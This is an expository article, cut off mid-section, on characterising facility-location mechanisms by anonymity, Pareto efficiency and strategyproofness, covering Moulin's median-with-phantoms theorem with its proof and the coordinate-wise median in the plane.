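# Characterising location mechanisms by anonymity, Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness

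## The location problem, the three axioms and what a characterisation says

A location mechanism is a fixed procedure that takes the places members of a group name as their favourites and returns one place for something they will share. Location mechanisms are part of social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and of mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with rules for people who may act strategically. The place can be literal, such as a site for a hospital or a playground. Walsh (2021) points out in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* that it can also be a tax rate or a room temperature, since these are points on a scale.

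Researchers have asked which procedures for choosing a location treat everyone alike, never pass over a location that would be better for someone and worse for no one, and never give anyone a reason to lie. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that on a line these procedures choose the median of people's preferred points, sometimes with a few fixed votes added. Hans Peters, Hans van der Stel and Ton Storcken showed in 1992 that in the plane they take the median along each of two perpendicular axes, which works only for an odd number of people.

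### A bus stop for three people

Three people live at 30, 40 and 50 on a street numbered from 0 to 100, and each wants a new bus stop as close to home as possible. Suppose the council puts the stop at the average of the locations they report. If all three are honest, the stop goes at 40. But if the person at 30 reports 0 instead, the average drops to 30, where that person lives. Similarly, if the other two are honest, the person at 50 can move the stop to 50 by reporting 80.

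If everyone reports strategically, the only stable reports are 0 from the person at 30, 20 from the person at 40 and 100 from the person at 50. Their average is 40, and nobody can gain by changing their report alone. The stop is back where honest reports would have put it, even though all three reports are false.

If the council instead takes the median, the middle report, honest reports again put the stop at 40. The person at 30 cannot move the stop by reporting anything up to 40, and a higher report moves it further from their home. Reporting 45, for example, makes the median 45. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the person at 50, and the person at 40 already has the best possible result. The argument works for any odd number of people, because anyone to the left of the median can shift it only by reporting a place to its right, which moves the result further from them.

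### Preferences and mechanisms

Each participant, or agent, i has a favourite location xᵢ that only that agent knows. A mechanism (or rule) is a deterministic function f that maps the n reported locations to an outcome f(x₁, …, xₙ). It uses only the agents' reported favourites, not how they rank other locations, a restriction that theorists call "peak-only" or "tops-only".

The argument for the median relied on only one fact about people's preferences, that moving further from their ideal point in the same direction is worse. Preferences with this property are *single-peaked*. In symbols, if b < a ≤ xᵢ or xᵢ ≤ a < b, then agent i prefers a to b. This doesn't determine how an agent ranks places on opposite sides of the peak, so an office worker whose ideal temperature is 21 degrees may prefer 17 to 22.

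An agent with *Euclidean* preferences prefers a to b exactly when ‖a − xᵢ‖ < ‖b − xᵢ‖, where the bars stand for straight-line distance, so the favourite point xᵢ determines the whole ranking. The definition works in the plane as well as on a line.

The class of preferences a theorem assumes matters because a mechanism can be strategyproof for one class and not for another. Suppose a mechanism chooses between sites at 0 and 10 by picking the one nearer to a single agent's reported location. An agent at 4 who reports truthfully gets site 0, and if the agent cares only about distance, lying cannot help. If the agent's preferences are merely single-peaked, it may prefer 10 to 0, and then it gains by reporting 9.

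### The three axioms

In social choice theory, an axiom is a property that someone has argued a mechanism should have, stated precisely enough to reason with. This differs from the use in logic, where an axiom is something obviously true.

A mechanism f is **anonymous** if permuting the agents' reports never changes the outcome, that is, if f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every permutation σ of the agents. Checking swaps of two agents is enough, because every permutation is a sequence of such swaps.

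**Pareto efficiency**, which Walsh calls Pareto optimality, requires that no other outcome is better for one agent and worse for none. Write y ≽ᵢ z for "agent i likes y at least as much as z", and y ≻ᵢ z for "agent i likes y more than z". Then there is no y with y ≽ᵢ f(x) for every i and y ≻ᵢ f(x) for some i. On a line, this means the outcome must lie between the leftmost and the rightmost report. If it lies outside that interval, moving it to the nearer end is better for every agent. If it lies inside, any move takes it further from one of the two end agents. Some authors use a weaker version, which rules out only outcomes that every agent would like to replace with the same alternative. On a line, the two versions admit the same mechanisms.

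**Strategyproofness** means that no agent can get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Formally, f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≽ᵢ f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every false report x′ᵢ and every x₋ᵢ, where x₋ᵢ denotes the reports of everyone except i.

The average is anonymous and, on a line, Pareto efficient, but it is not strategyproof. The median of an odd number of reports satisfies all three axioms.

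Economists often use the term "incentive compatibility" for strategyproofness. The term also covers weaker conditions, such as honesty being best for an agent on average, given its beliefs about the others. In the theorems on locations it means strategyproofness, the strongest form, under which honesty is best even if the agent knows all the other reports, and even if those reports are lies.

A fourth property, unanimity, often appears in proofs. A mechanism is *unanimous* if f(x, …, x) = x, meaning that it returns x whenever every agent reports x. Pareto efficiency implies unanimity, because when every agent reports x, any other outcome is worse for all of them. The converse is false. For example, a mechanism that returns the common report when there is one and 0 otherwise is unanimous, but for reports of 30, 40 and 50 it returns 0, and all three agents would prefer 30.

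Restricting preferences makes it possible to satisfy all three axioms. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if there are at least three alternatives and agents may rank them in any order, a deterministic voting rule that is strategyproof and lets every alternative win must be a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite always wins. Single-peaked preferences avoid this result because they exclude many of those rankings.

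The median can be manipulated outside that class. Suppose the person at 30 wants the stop near home or, failing that, near work at 50, and has no use for one at 40. Honest reports of 30, 40 and 50 put the stop at 40, that person's worst option of the three. If that person instead reports 50, the stop goes at 50. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) examines how much an agent needs to know about the other reports before such a lie is safe.

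### Axioms as sets of mechanisms

Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, propose reading such theorems by identifying each axiom A with the set I(A) of all mechanisms that satisfy it. Imposing two axioms then means intersecting their sets, and "Pareto efficiency implies unanimity" means that the set for efficiency lies inside the set for unanimity.

For example, suppose there are three agents and only two possible sites, 0 and 1. There are eight possible lists of reports, and a mechanism assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 mechanisms. A mechanism is strategyproof in this case exactly when no single agent can change the outcome from 1 to 0 by switching its report from 0 to 1.

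| Axioms imposed | Mechanisms that remain, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | 16 |
| Pareto efficiency | 64 |
| Strategyproofness | 20 |
| Anonymity and Pareto efficiency | 4 |
| Anonymity and strategyproofness | 5 |
| Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness | 18 |
| All three | 3 |

One of the three remaining mechanisms chooses site 1 when at least one agent reports it, another when at least two do, and the third only when all three do. Each is equivalent to taking the median of the three reports and two fixed votes, called phantoms. The phantoms are at 1 and 1 for the first mechanism, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0 and 0 for the third.

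A *characterisation* is a theorem that the mechanisms satisfying the axioms are exactly those of a stated form. The proof must show that every mechanism of that form satisfies the axioms, which is usually quick to check, and that no other mechanism does, which takes most of the work.

The three axioms together can allow a whole family of mechanisms, exactly one, or none. On a line, they allow the medians of the n reports and n − 1 phantoms, which is Moulin's theorem as stated in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026). In the plane with an odd number of agents, they allow a single mechanism once the axes are fixed. In the plane with an even number, they allow none, which is an impossibility theorem.

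Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, also found that either one peak-only rule or none satisfies the three axioms, in this case for choosing an interval, such as the opening and closing time of an event. Each agent has a favourite interval and likes others less as their endpoints move away from it. For an odd number of agents, the median rule takes the median of the starting points and the median of the end points. Reports of 9 to 17, 10 to 12 and 14 to 20 o'clock therefore give 10 to 17, which nobody proposed. The peak-only rules that are anonymous and strategyproof form a large family, medians with n + 1 fixed intervals added. Requiring efficiency as well leaves only the plain median if n is odd and no rule if n is even.

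The number of agents, the space and the class of preferences are as much a part of the theorem as the axioms are. Endriss and Schmidtlein treat conditions of this kind as part of the definition of a rule rather than as axioms. The definition fixes the collection of mechanisms from which the axioms then select. Anyone checking a published result should read that definition as carefully as the axioms.

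### What "minimal" claims

A set of axioms is *minimal* if dropping any one of them lets in further mechanisms. Minimality, too, depends on the setting. The table shows that the three axioms are minimal for three agents and two sites, since every pair of axioms leaves more than three mechanisms. They are not minimal for two agents and two sites, because anonymity and efficiency alone leave only the minimum and the maximum of the reports. Both are strategyproof, so the third axiom rules out nothing further.

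Walsh claims that in the plane, with an odd number of agents and Euclidean distance, anonymity, Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness are a minimal combination of axioms that characterises the coordinate-wise median. Walsh's support for this claim is a list of mechanisms that each satisfy two of the axioms and violate the third.

A minimal set of axioms need not consist of the weakest possible ones. On a line, *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* gives Moulin's theorem with unanimity in place of Pareto efficiency, and the family of mechanisms is the same. Unanimity is the weaker axiom, so this version of the theorem is stronger.

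A minimal set of axioms need not be the only set that characterises a mechanism. Nakada and Yoshimura characterise the median on a line, for an odd number of agents, without assuming strategyproofness. They keep efficiency and add two conditions borrowed from robust statistics. Roughly, the chosen point must never lose a majority vote against an unchosen one, however the agents rank the places other than their favourites, and changes in the most extreme reports must not affect the choice.

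### What axiomatic work is for

The median has several characterisations. One use of a characterisation is to explain a rule that people already use or like. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016), a paper on electing committees, calls the discovery of a characterisation for a voting rule "hard to overestimate", because committing to the rule means committing to the axioms that define it.

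The economist William Thomson argues in *Characterizations and Impossibilities* (2023) that the main aim of axiomatic work is to learn what axioms imply in different combinations and where they must be traded off against each other. He rejects the common view that the main aim is to characterise particular rules. In *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (2001), he had already urged researchers to see each study as part of a wider axiomatic programme. In an interview with Chun and Chambers, *William Thomson* (2021), he described the goal of that programme as tracing the boundary between compatible and incompatible lists of properties.

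There is a good reason to side with Thomson and start from the axioms. Formally, "always choose the median" is itself an axiom that characterises the median, but nobody learns anything from that characterisation. Endriss and Schmidtlein quote the economist Philippe Mongin, who points out that axioms and rules are the same kind of mathematical object, so a characterisation is interesting because of principles that one can attach to the axioms and cannot read off the rule. A researcher who starts with a favourite mechanism can usually find axioms that single it out, but those axioms may have little else to recommend them. Thomson's test, in the interview, is whether the man on the street would understand the idea behind an axiom and endorse it, at least in some circumstances. Anonymity, efficiency and strategyproofness do well on that test. On this view, it is also a full result that no mechanism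 satisfies all three axioms for an even number of agents in the plane, because a planner who knows this can stop looking and decide which axiom to give up.

Still, the other camp is right that a characterisation can be useful, whether the mechanism or the axioms came first. Suppose a town with an odd number of voters already locates its facilities by the coordinate-wise median, and the voters care only about straight-line distance. The town can conclude from the theorem for the plane that any other anonymous and efficient mechanism is open to manipulation, unless it is the same kind of median along a different pair of perpendicular axes.

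The role such theorems should play in practical design is less clear. *The Role of Characterizations in Market Design* (Schummer and Serizawa, 2019) discusses whether researchers who design real allocation systems should make characterisations a primary objective. Those systems have institutional constraints that abstract models leave out, although designers can often write the constraints as axioms. For example, a town may be able to build only on four vacant plots, and a theorem that allows a facility at any point on a street does not automatically apply to that town.

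## Deriving the mechanisms on a line

Moulin's theorem lists all the anonymous and strategyproof mechanisms on a line. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) assumes that agents have single-peaked preferences and that each agent reports only its favourite point. For n agents and sites on the interval [0, 1], the theorem has two parts.

1. A peak-only mechanism is anonymous and strategyproof if and only if there are n + 1 phantoms such that the outcome is always the median of the n reports and the n + 1 phantoms.
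2. A peak-only mechanism is anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient if and only if there are n − 1 phantoms such that the outcome is always the median of the n reports and the n − 1 phantoms.

The phantoms can be anywhere in [0, 1], and several can share a location. The designer chooses them, and they do not depend on the agents' reports. Both parts take the median of an odd number of votes (2n + 1 or 2n − 1), so the median is a single point even when the number of agents is even.

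Suppose three agents report 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the two phantoms are at 0.4 and 0.5. In order, the five votes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the outcome is the median, 0.5, which no agent reported.

Moulin proved the theorem for the whole real line, where a phantom can also be at plus or minus infinity. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, showed that it holds for any set of at least two points on the line. Weymark credits the word "phantom" to Border and Jordan (1983).

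### Why these medians satisfy the axioms

A median depends on the votes and not on who cast them, so the mechanism is anonymous.

Strategyproofness follows from the bus stop argument. Phantoms are fixed votes, so an agent who lies can still only move the median away from its favourite location.

The mechanisms are also group strategyproof, meaning that no group of agents can lie in a way that makes all its members better off. If a joint lie moves the median to the right of m, fewer votes than before are at or to the left of m. So some member of the group whose favourite is at or to the left of m must have reported a point to its right, and that member is worse off. Weymark notes that the theorems therefore also hold with group strategyproofness.

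Efficiency depends on the number of phantoms. With n − 1 phantoms, the median is the nth smallest of 2n − 1 votes. The phantoms cannot fill the first n places, so at least one report is at or below the median and, by symmetry, at least one is at or above it. The outcome therefore lies between the lowest and highest reports, which is what efficiency requires on a line. With n + 1 phantoms, the outcome can fall outside this range. If all the phantoms are at 0.5, the outcome is 0.5 even when every agent reports 0.9.

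### Why no other mechanism does

The proof of the other direction takes four steps. It builds the phantoms from the outcomes that a mechanism gives when every agent reports an endpoint of the interval. Nath's lecture slides, *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, use this construction for a finite set of sites, and *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends it to mechanisms that are not anonymous.

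Step 1 considers a single agent, with the reports of all the others fixed. Let g(t) be the outcome when this agent reports t. The agent's option set is the set of values of g.

Suppose g(t) lies to the right of t. Then no other report s can lead to an outcome to the left of g(t). If one did, some single-peaked preference with its peak at t would rank g(s) above g(t). Every such preference does if g(s) lies between t and g(t). At least one does if g(s) lies to the left of t, because single-peakedness does not restrict how an agent compares points on opposite sides of its peak. The mechanism uses only the peak, so an agent with that preference gets g(t) by reporting truthfully but would gain by reporting s, which contradicts strategyproofness. Hence an outcome to the right of the agent's report is the leftmost point of the option set and, by symmetry, an outcome to the left is the rightmost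 point.

Now let a = g(0) and b = g(1). These are the leftmost and the rightmost points of the option set. (If g(0) = 0, nothing can lie further left, and if g(0) > 0, the argument above applies.) There are three cases:

- If t < a, the outcome lies to the right of t, so it is a.
- If t > b, the outcome lies to the left of t, so it is b.
- If a ≤ t ≤ b, the outcome is t. An outcome to the right of t would have to be a, and an outcome to the left of t would have to be b, and neither is on the required side.

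In one formula, g(t) = min{b, max{a, t}}, which is the median of t, a and b. The mechanism *clamps* the agent's report to the interval from a to b, so the agent gets its favourite if that lies in the interval and the nearer endpoint otherwise. In the numerical example, when the others report 0.2 and 0.9, the third agent's interval runs from 0.4 to 0.5. Its favourite is 0.6, so it gets 0.5.

The later steps use two consequences of clamping. First, raising a report never lowers the outcome. Second, an agent whose report is strictly to the left of the outcome could report 0 instead without changing the outcome, and an agent whose report is strictly to the right could likewise report 1.

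Step 2 defines the phantoms. Let pₖ be the outcome when k agents report 1 and the other n − k report 0. By anonymity, pₖ doesn't depend on which k agents report 1. If one more agent raises its report from 0 to 1, the outcome changes from pₖ to pₖ₊₁, and by Step 1 it cannot fall. Hence p₀ ≤ p₁ ≤ … ≤ pₙ.

Step 3 uses efficiency. If everyone reports 0, the only efficient outcome is 0, so p₀ = 0. Likewise, pₙ = 1. Without efficiency, p₀ and pₙ can take any values, as long as the sequence does not decrease.

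Step 4 takes an arbitrary list of reports with outcome z. Let L be the number of reports to the left of z, E the number at z and R the number to the right. If the L agents move to 0 and the R agents move to 1, one at a time, the outcome stays at z throughout, by Step 1.

If E = 0, every agent is now at an end, with R of them at 1, so z = p_R. The original reports and the phantoms together make 2n + 1 votes. The L reports and the R phantoms p₀, …, p_{R−1} are at or below z, and the R reports and the L phantoms p_{R+1}, …, pₙ are at or above it. Since L + R = n, there are n votes on each side of p_R, so z is the median.

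If E > 0, some agents are still at z. Moving them all to 0 cannot raise the outcome, and moving them all to 1 cannot lower it, so p_R ≤ z ≤ p_{R+E}. The votes at or below z therefore include L + E reports and the R + 1 phantoms p₀, …, p_R, for a total of n + 1. The votes at or above z include E + R reports and the L + 1 phantoms p_{R+E}, …, pₙ, also a total of n + 1. Since there are 2n + 1 votes, z is their median.

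This proves the first part of the theorem. For the second part, efficiency requires p₀ = 0 and pₙ = 1. These are the lowest and highest possible votes, so removing both leaves the median unchanged, and n − 1 phantoms remain.

In the example, p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.5 and p₃ = 1. The outcome 0.5 has one report to its left and two to its right. Moving the left agent to 0 and the other two to 1 keeps the outcome at p₂ = 0.5. If the middle agent reports 0.45 instead of 0.6, the outcome is that agent's report, 0.45, which lies between p₁ and p₂ as the case E > 0 requires.

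### A family of mechanisms

The three axioms do not single out one mechanism on a line. Each choice of n − 1 phantoms gives a different one, because the phantoms are themselves outcomes of the mechanism. For three agents, some members of the family are:

| Phantoms | Mechanism | Outcome for 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | The lowest report | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 | The ordinary median | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | The highest report | 0.9 |
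| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, unless all reports are on one side of it; then the report nearest to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | Any one agent can keep the outcome at 0.4 or above, and any two can keep it at 0.5 or above | 0.5 |

The last row shows what the phantoms mean in general. Any k agents can guarantee an outcome of at least pₖ by reporting pₖ or more, whatever the others report. Moving pₖ to the right therefore gives groups of k agents more power to pull the outcome right.

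For n agents, placing all n − 1 phantoms at 0 gives the minimum report, and placing them all at 1 gives the maximum. When n is odd, placing half at each end gives the ordinary median. When n is even, n − 1 is odd, so placing equal numbers at each end leaves one phantom over. With four agents and phantoms at 0, b and 1, the outcome is b if b lies between the two middle reports, and otherwise the middle report nearer to b. Averaging the two middle reports, the usual convention in statistics, is not strategyproof and so is not in the family. With reports of 0.2 and 0.4 from two agents it gives 0.3, and the agent at 0.4 can move the outcome to 0.4 by reporting 0.6.

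With three agents on a street with whole-numbered addresses from 0 to 100, there are 4,598,126 anonymous and strategyproof peak-only mechanisms, one for each way to place four phantoms. Of these, 5,151 are efficient, one for each way to place two phantoms. With only two sites, the counts are 5 and 3, as in the table of 256 mechanisms in the previous section.

Moulin concluded that in this setting it "makes little sense to object against the Condorcet procedure" (choosing the median peak) "or one of its variants". But those variants include choosing the lowest report, which lets a single agent move the outcome to 0 against the wishes of everyone else. The theorem is a good argument for taking a median of some kind, but further axioms are needed to justify preferring the ordinary median to the rest of the family.

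The proof also gives a quick test for a proposed mechanism. We compute its outcomes when every report is 0 or 1, treat these as phantoms, and check whether the resulting median matches the mechanism on other reports. For three agents, the average gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at the extreme reports. If it satisfied the axioms, it would have to be the median with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3. But for reports of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, that median is 0.6 and the average is about 0.57, so the average fails the test. This agrees with the bus stop example, where agents could manipulate the average.

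### Unanimity is enough

For strategyproof mechanisms on a line, unanimity and Pareto efficiency are equivalent, and the proof needs only Step 1.

Suppose a strategyproof and unanimous mechanism gives an inefficient outcome z. Then z lies outside the range of the reports, say to the left of all of them. Let m be the leftmost report. Each agent's report lies to the right of z, so by Step 1, z is the rightmost point the agent can bring about, and any other report to the right of z also gives z. If we change the agents' reports to m one at a time, the outcome stays at z. The mechanism then gives z when everyone reports m, which contradicts unanimity.

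For example, if reports of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 led to 0.3, then three reports of 0.4 would also lead to 0.3.

It is enough to assume the even weaker condition that the mechanism is *onto*, meaning that every site is the outcome for at least one list of reports. If a strategyproof mechanism is onto, then for any site x, some list of reports leads to x. The first agent's option set then contains x, so by Step 1 the agent also gets x by reporting x. Changing the reports to x one after another therefore keeps the outcome at x. This shows that the mechanism is unanimous, and so it is efficient. The argument does not use anonymity.

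Published versions of Moulin's theorem therefore pair different axioms with anonymity and strategyproofness, but they state the same result. Nath's slides use "onto". *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025), a paper on voters who can approve an interval of alternatives, uses unanimity and notes that Moulin's own axioms were slightly stronger.

### Without anonymity

Step 1 does not use anonymity, so clamping also holds for mechanisms that treat agents differently. Moulin characterised this larger class as well. Let N be the set of all agents. For every group S of agents, including the empty group, there is a fixed number a(S), and the outcome is

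f(x₁, …, xₙ) = min over all S ⊆ N of max{a(S), the highest report in S}.

The numbers must not increase as groups grow, so a(T) ≤ a(S) whenever S is part of T. For the empty group, the maximum is a(∅). This is the *min-max form*, and *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives a recent statement of it. It uses 2ⁿ numbers, one for each group, while the anonymous case needs only n + 1.

On [0, 1], a(S) is the outcome when the members of S report 0 and everyone else reports 1. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, explain the formula as a division of power among groups. If all members of S report a(S) or less, the outcome is at most a(S), whatever the others report. The outcome is the smallest x for which some group S has a(S) ≤ x and all its members report x or less.

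Efficiency adds only the conditions a(∅) = 1 and a(N) = 0. For example, dictatorship by agent j has a(S) = 0 for every group S that contains j and a(S) = 1 for every other group.

Weymark derived the median form from the min-max form. Under anonymity, a(S) depends only on the size of S, so the 2ⁿ numbers reduce to n + 1 numbers b₀ ≥ b₁ ≥ … ≥ bₙ, where b_j is the value for groups of j agents. The min-max formula with these numbers equals the median of the n reports and b₀, …, bₙ. In the notation of the proof above, b_j is p_{n−j}, because when j agents are at 0, the other n − j are at 1.

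The running example has b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.4 and b₃ = 0. Its eight groups give these values:

| Group S | max{a(S), highest report in S} |
|---|---|
| No one | 1 |
| Agent at 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent at 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent at 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agents at 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Any group of two or three that includes the agent at 0.9 | 0.9 |

The smallest value is 0.5, which is also the median of the reports and the phantoms. Weymark's proof of the efficient case swaps the labels b₀ and bₙ at one point, but the slip is harmless because a median does not depend on how its votes are labelled.

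Moulin proved the median theorem and the min-max theorem separately. Weymark's approach takes less work if one needs both, but the direct proof is easier to check for someone interested only in anonymous mechanisms.

### Mechanisms that use more than the favourites

The theorem as Moulin stated it covers only peak-only mechanisms. A mechanism could instead ask agents for their complete rankings of the sites.

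This matters if the only axioms are anonymity and strategyproofness. Massó and Moreno de Barreda give the example of a majority vote between the two ends of the interval, 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if more than half of the agents strictly prefer 1 to 0, and 0 otherwise. The vote is anonymous and strategyproof, but it is not peak-only, since two agents with their peaks at 0.4 may rank 0 and 1 differently. It is therefore not a median with phantoms.

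This mechanism differs from the others in having a gap between its two possible outcomes. Weymark proved that a strategyproof mechanism for single-peaked preferences is peak-only if and only if its possible outcomes form an interval. The proof that a gap rules out peak-onlyness is short. Suppose x and z are possible outcomes and no point between them is, and let y be a site between them. If all agents have their peak at y and like x best among the possible outcomes, a strategyproof mechanism must choose x. If they all have their peak at y but like z best among the possible outcomes, it must choose z. The peaks are the same in both cases but the outcomes differ, so the mechanism is not peak-only.

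An efficient mechanism must choose any site that all agents like best, so it can produce every site. Its outcomes therefore have no gaps, and by Weymark's theorem it is peak-only. So the restriction to peak-only mechanisms is redundant in the second part of Moulin's theorem, though not in the first.

Continuity can replace it in the first part. A mechanism is continuous if small changes in the agents' preferences cause only small changes in the outcome. In *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, Ching (1998) proved that when agents have continuous single-peaked preferences over the level of a public good, a mechanism is strategyproof and continuous if and only if it is an "augmented" median. Augmented medians include mechanisms that are not anonymous. The outcome is the median of the n peaks and n + 1 phantoms, and the order of the agents' peaks determines which numbers from a list of 2ⁿ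 serve as the phantoms.

With two agents, for example, a mechanism can take the median of the two reports and a phantom that is at 0.3 when agent 1 is on the left and at 0.8 when agent 2 is. If agent 1 reports 0.1 and agent 2 reports 0.9, the outcome is 0.3. If they swap reports, the outcome is 0.8, so it is closer to agent 1 than to agent 2 both times. The mechanism is efficient and strategyproof but not anonymous. If the phantom did not depend on the order of the agents, the mechanism would be one of Moulin's medians.

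Continuity and the peak-only condition restrict strategyproof mechanisms in similar ways. Jennings and colleagues prove that a peak-only strategyproof mechanism is continuous, because clamping implies that moving a report moves the outcome by at most the same distance. Continuity also rules out the majority vote between 0 and 1, since a single agent changing its vote can move the outcome from one end to the other. *Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) cites Ching for the claim that the peak-only condition is redundant. This is true for onto mechanisms but not for all strategyproof ones, since the majority vote is strategyproof but not peak-only.

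### When only distance matters

Strategyproofness is a weaker requirement on a smaller class of preferences, so more mechanisms may satisfy it. Massó and Moreno de Barreda characterised the strategyproof mechanisms on [0, 1] for agents with Euclidean preferences, which they call symmetric single-peaked. Every mechanism is then peak-only, since an agent's peak determines its whole ranking.

Step 1 of the proof fails for distance-based preferences, because it requires that an agent with its peak at t can prefer some point to the left of t over a nearer point on the right. Without this, an agent's option set can have gaps.

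For example, the mechanism in the previous section that picks whichever of two sites is nearer to a single agent's report is strategyproof if the agent cares only about distance, but not for all single-peaked preferences.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda proved that all the additional anonymous mechanisms are what they call "disturbed medians". A disturbed median is built from a median of the n reports and n + 1 phantoms, together with some non-overlapping gaps between the lowest and the highest phantom, none of which contains a phantom. Whenever the median falls inside a gap, the outcome is the nearer end of that gap. There is a similar construction for mechanisms that are not anonymous.

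The derivation needs care only when the median falls exactly in the middle of a gap. The mechanism can then choose either end, and its choice can depend on how many reports lie to the left of the midpoint, at it and to its right. But moving a report to the right must never switch the choice from the right end to the left end. Suppose there are two agents, the mechanism uses the higher report, and the gap runs from 0.4 to 0.6. It chooses 0.4 if both agents report 0.5, and 0.6 if one reports 0.5 and the other less. If one agent is at 0.45 and the other reports 0.5, the first gets 0.6 by being honest and 0.4 by reporting 0.5. The agent gains by lying, so this tie-breaking rule is not strategyproof.

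Massó and Moreno de Barreda see these gaps as useful when some sites are unavailable, since the designer can place the gaps there. When the designer can build anywhere, efficiency rules the gaps out. If every agent reports 0.45, an efficient mechanism must choose 0.45, while a mechanism with a gap from 0.4 to 0.6 chooses 0.4. The anonymous, strategyproof and efficient mechanisms are therefore exactly the medians with n − 1 phantoms, the same family as for all single-peaked preferences.

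With two agents, a strategyproof and unanimous mechanism leaves no gaps in an agent's option set. Suppose that when agent 2 reports 0.3, agent 1 can obtain the outcomes 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between. If agent 1's favourite point is 0.55, the outcome is 0.6. If agent 2's favourite is 0.3, it could report 0.55 instead, and by unanimity the outcome would be 0.55. This is closer to 0.3, so agent 2 gains by lying. The same argument works for any gap, because unanimity puts agent 2's report in agent 1's option set, and therefore outside the gap.

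The equivalence of unanimity and efficiency also holds for distance-based preferences. Its proof only moves reports towards the outcome, and an agent who already gets the nearest available point still gets it after moving closer to it. Schummer and Vohra use a similar argument to show that, on a road network, the outcome of a strategyproof and onto mechanism must lie between the agents' favourite points. The three-axiom version of Moulin's theorem therefore holds when only distance-based preferences are allowed, but the version without efficiency does not.

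## Deriving the mechanism in the plane

On a line, the three axioms allow a family of mechanisms, one for each way to place n − 1 phantoms. The axioms are much more restrictive in the plane. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1992), in *Pareto Optimality, Anonymity, and Strategy-Proofness in Location Problems*, proved the following theorem for agents with Euclidean preferences.

With an odd number of agents, a mechanism in the plane is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof if and only if it is the coordinate-wise median for some pair of perpendicular axes.

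To apply such a mechanism, the designer draws two perpendicular axes and takes the median of the reports along each. If three agents report (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), the medians are 1 and 0, so the facility goes to (1, 0). The designer places no phantoms and chooses only the direction of the axes.

### Why the coordinate-wise median satisfies the axioms

The mechanism is anonymous for the same reason as a median on a line.

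If an agent's favourite point is (x₁, x₂) and the outcome is (y₁, y₂), the squared distance between them is (y₁ − x₁)² + (y₂ − x₂)². The agent's first reported coordinate affects only y₁, and the second affects only y₂. By the argument for the line, reporting each coordinate honestly minimises the corresponding square, so honest reporting also minimises the sum and the mechanism is strategyproof. The same reasoning holds if the designer adds phantoms to either axis.

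On a line the protection extended to groups, but in the plane it does not. Suppose three agents are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The median is (0, 0), at distance 1 from each of the first two agents. If those two report (0.5, 0.5), they form a majority on each axis and the facility goes there, about 0.71 from each of them. *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton, 2012) proves that in two or more dimensions, any mechanism that can produce every site and that no group can manipulate is a dictatorship.

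Applying Pareto efficiency takes two steps. The first is to identify the efficient sites, which are exactly the points in the convex hull of the agents' locations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three agents, the hull is the triangle with the agents at its corners.

- Suppose a site y lies outside the hull, and let p be the point of the hull nearest to y. The line through p at right angles to the segment from p to y has the whole hull on the side away from y. Every agent is therefore nearer to p than to y, and y is inefficient.
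- Suppose y lies in the hull, and let z be any other site. The points that are at least as near to z as to y form a half-plane that does not contain y. If all the agents were in this half-plane, the whole hull would be too, including y. So at least one agent is strictly nearer to y, and z is not an improvement.

The second step is to show that the coordinate-wise median m = (m₁, m₂) lies in the hull. Suppose it does not. Then some line through m has every agent strictly on one side, so there are numbers v₁ and v₂ such that v₁(a − m₁) + v₂(b − m₂) > 0 for every agent's location (a, b). We can assume that v₁ and v₂ are nonnegative, because reversing an axis does not change the median of an odd number of reports. The sum can be positive only if a > m₁ or b > m₂, so every agent is strictly to the right of m or strictly above it.

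But at most (n − 1)/2 agents can be strictly to the right of the median on the first axis, and at most (n − 1)/2 strictly above the median on the second. Together these are at most n − 1 of the n agents, which is a contradiction.

The count is tight, and it fails when the number of agents is even. For two agents at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the middle reports on each axis are 0 and 1. Taking the lower one on both axes puts the facility at (0, 0), and taking the higher one puts it at (1, 1). Both points are at distance 1 from each agent, while the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71 from each. Taking the lower report on the first axis and the higher on the second fails for agents at (0, 0) and (1, 1), since it gives (0, 1).

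The counting argument also fails in three dimensions, where an agent can be beyond the median in three directions instead of two. Agents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the coordinate-wise median (0, 0, 0), at distance 1 from each. All three would prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is about 0.82 from each.

### From strategyproofness to medians

The harder part of the proof is showing that no other mechanism satisfies the axioms. This relies on Kim and Roush's (1984) result about continuous mechanisms.

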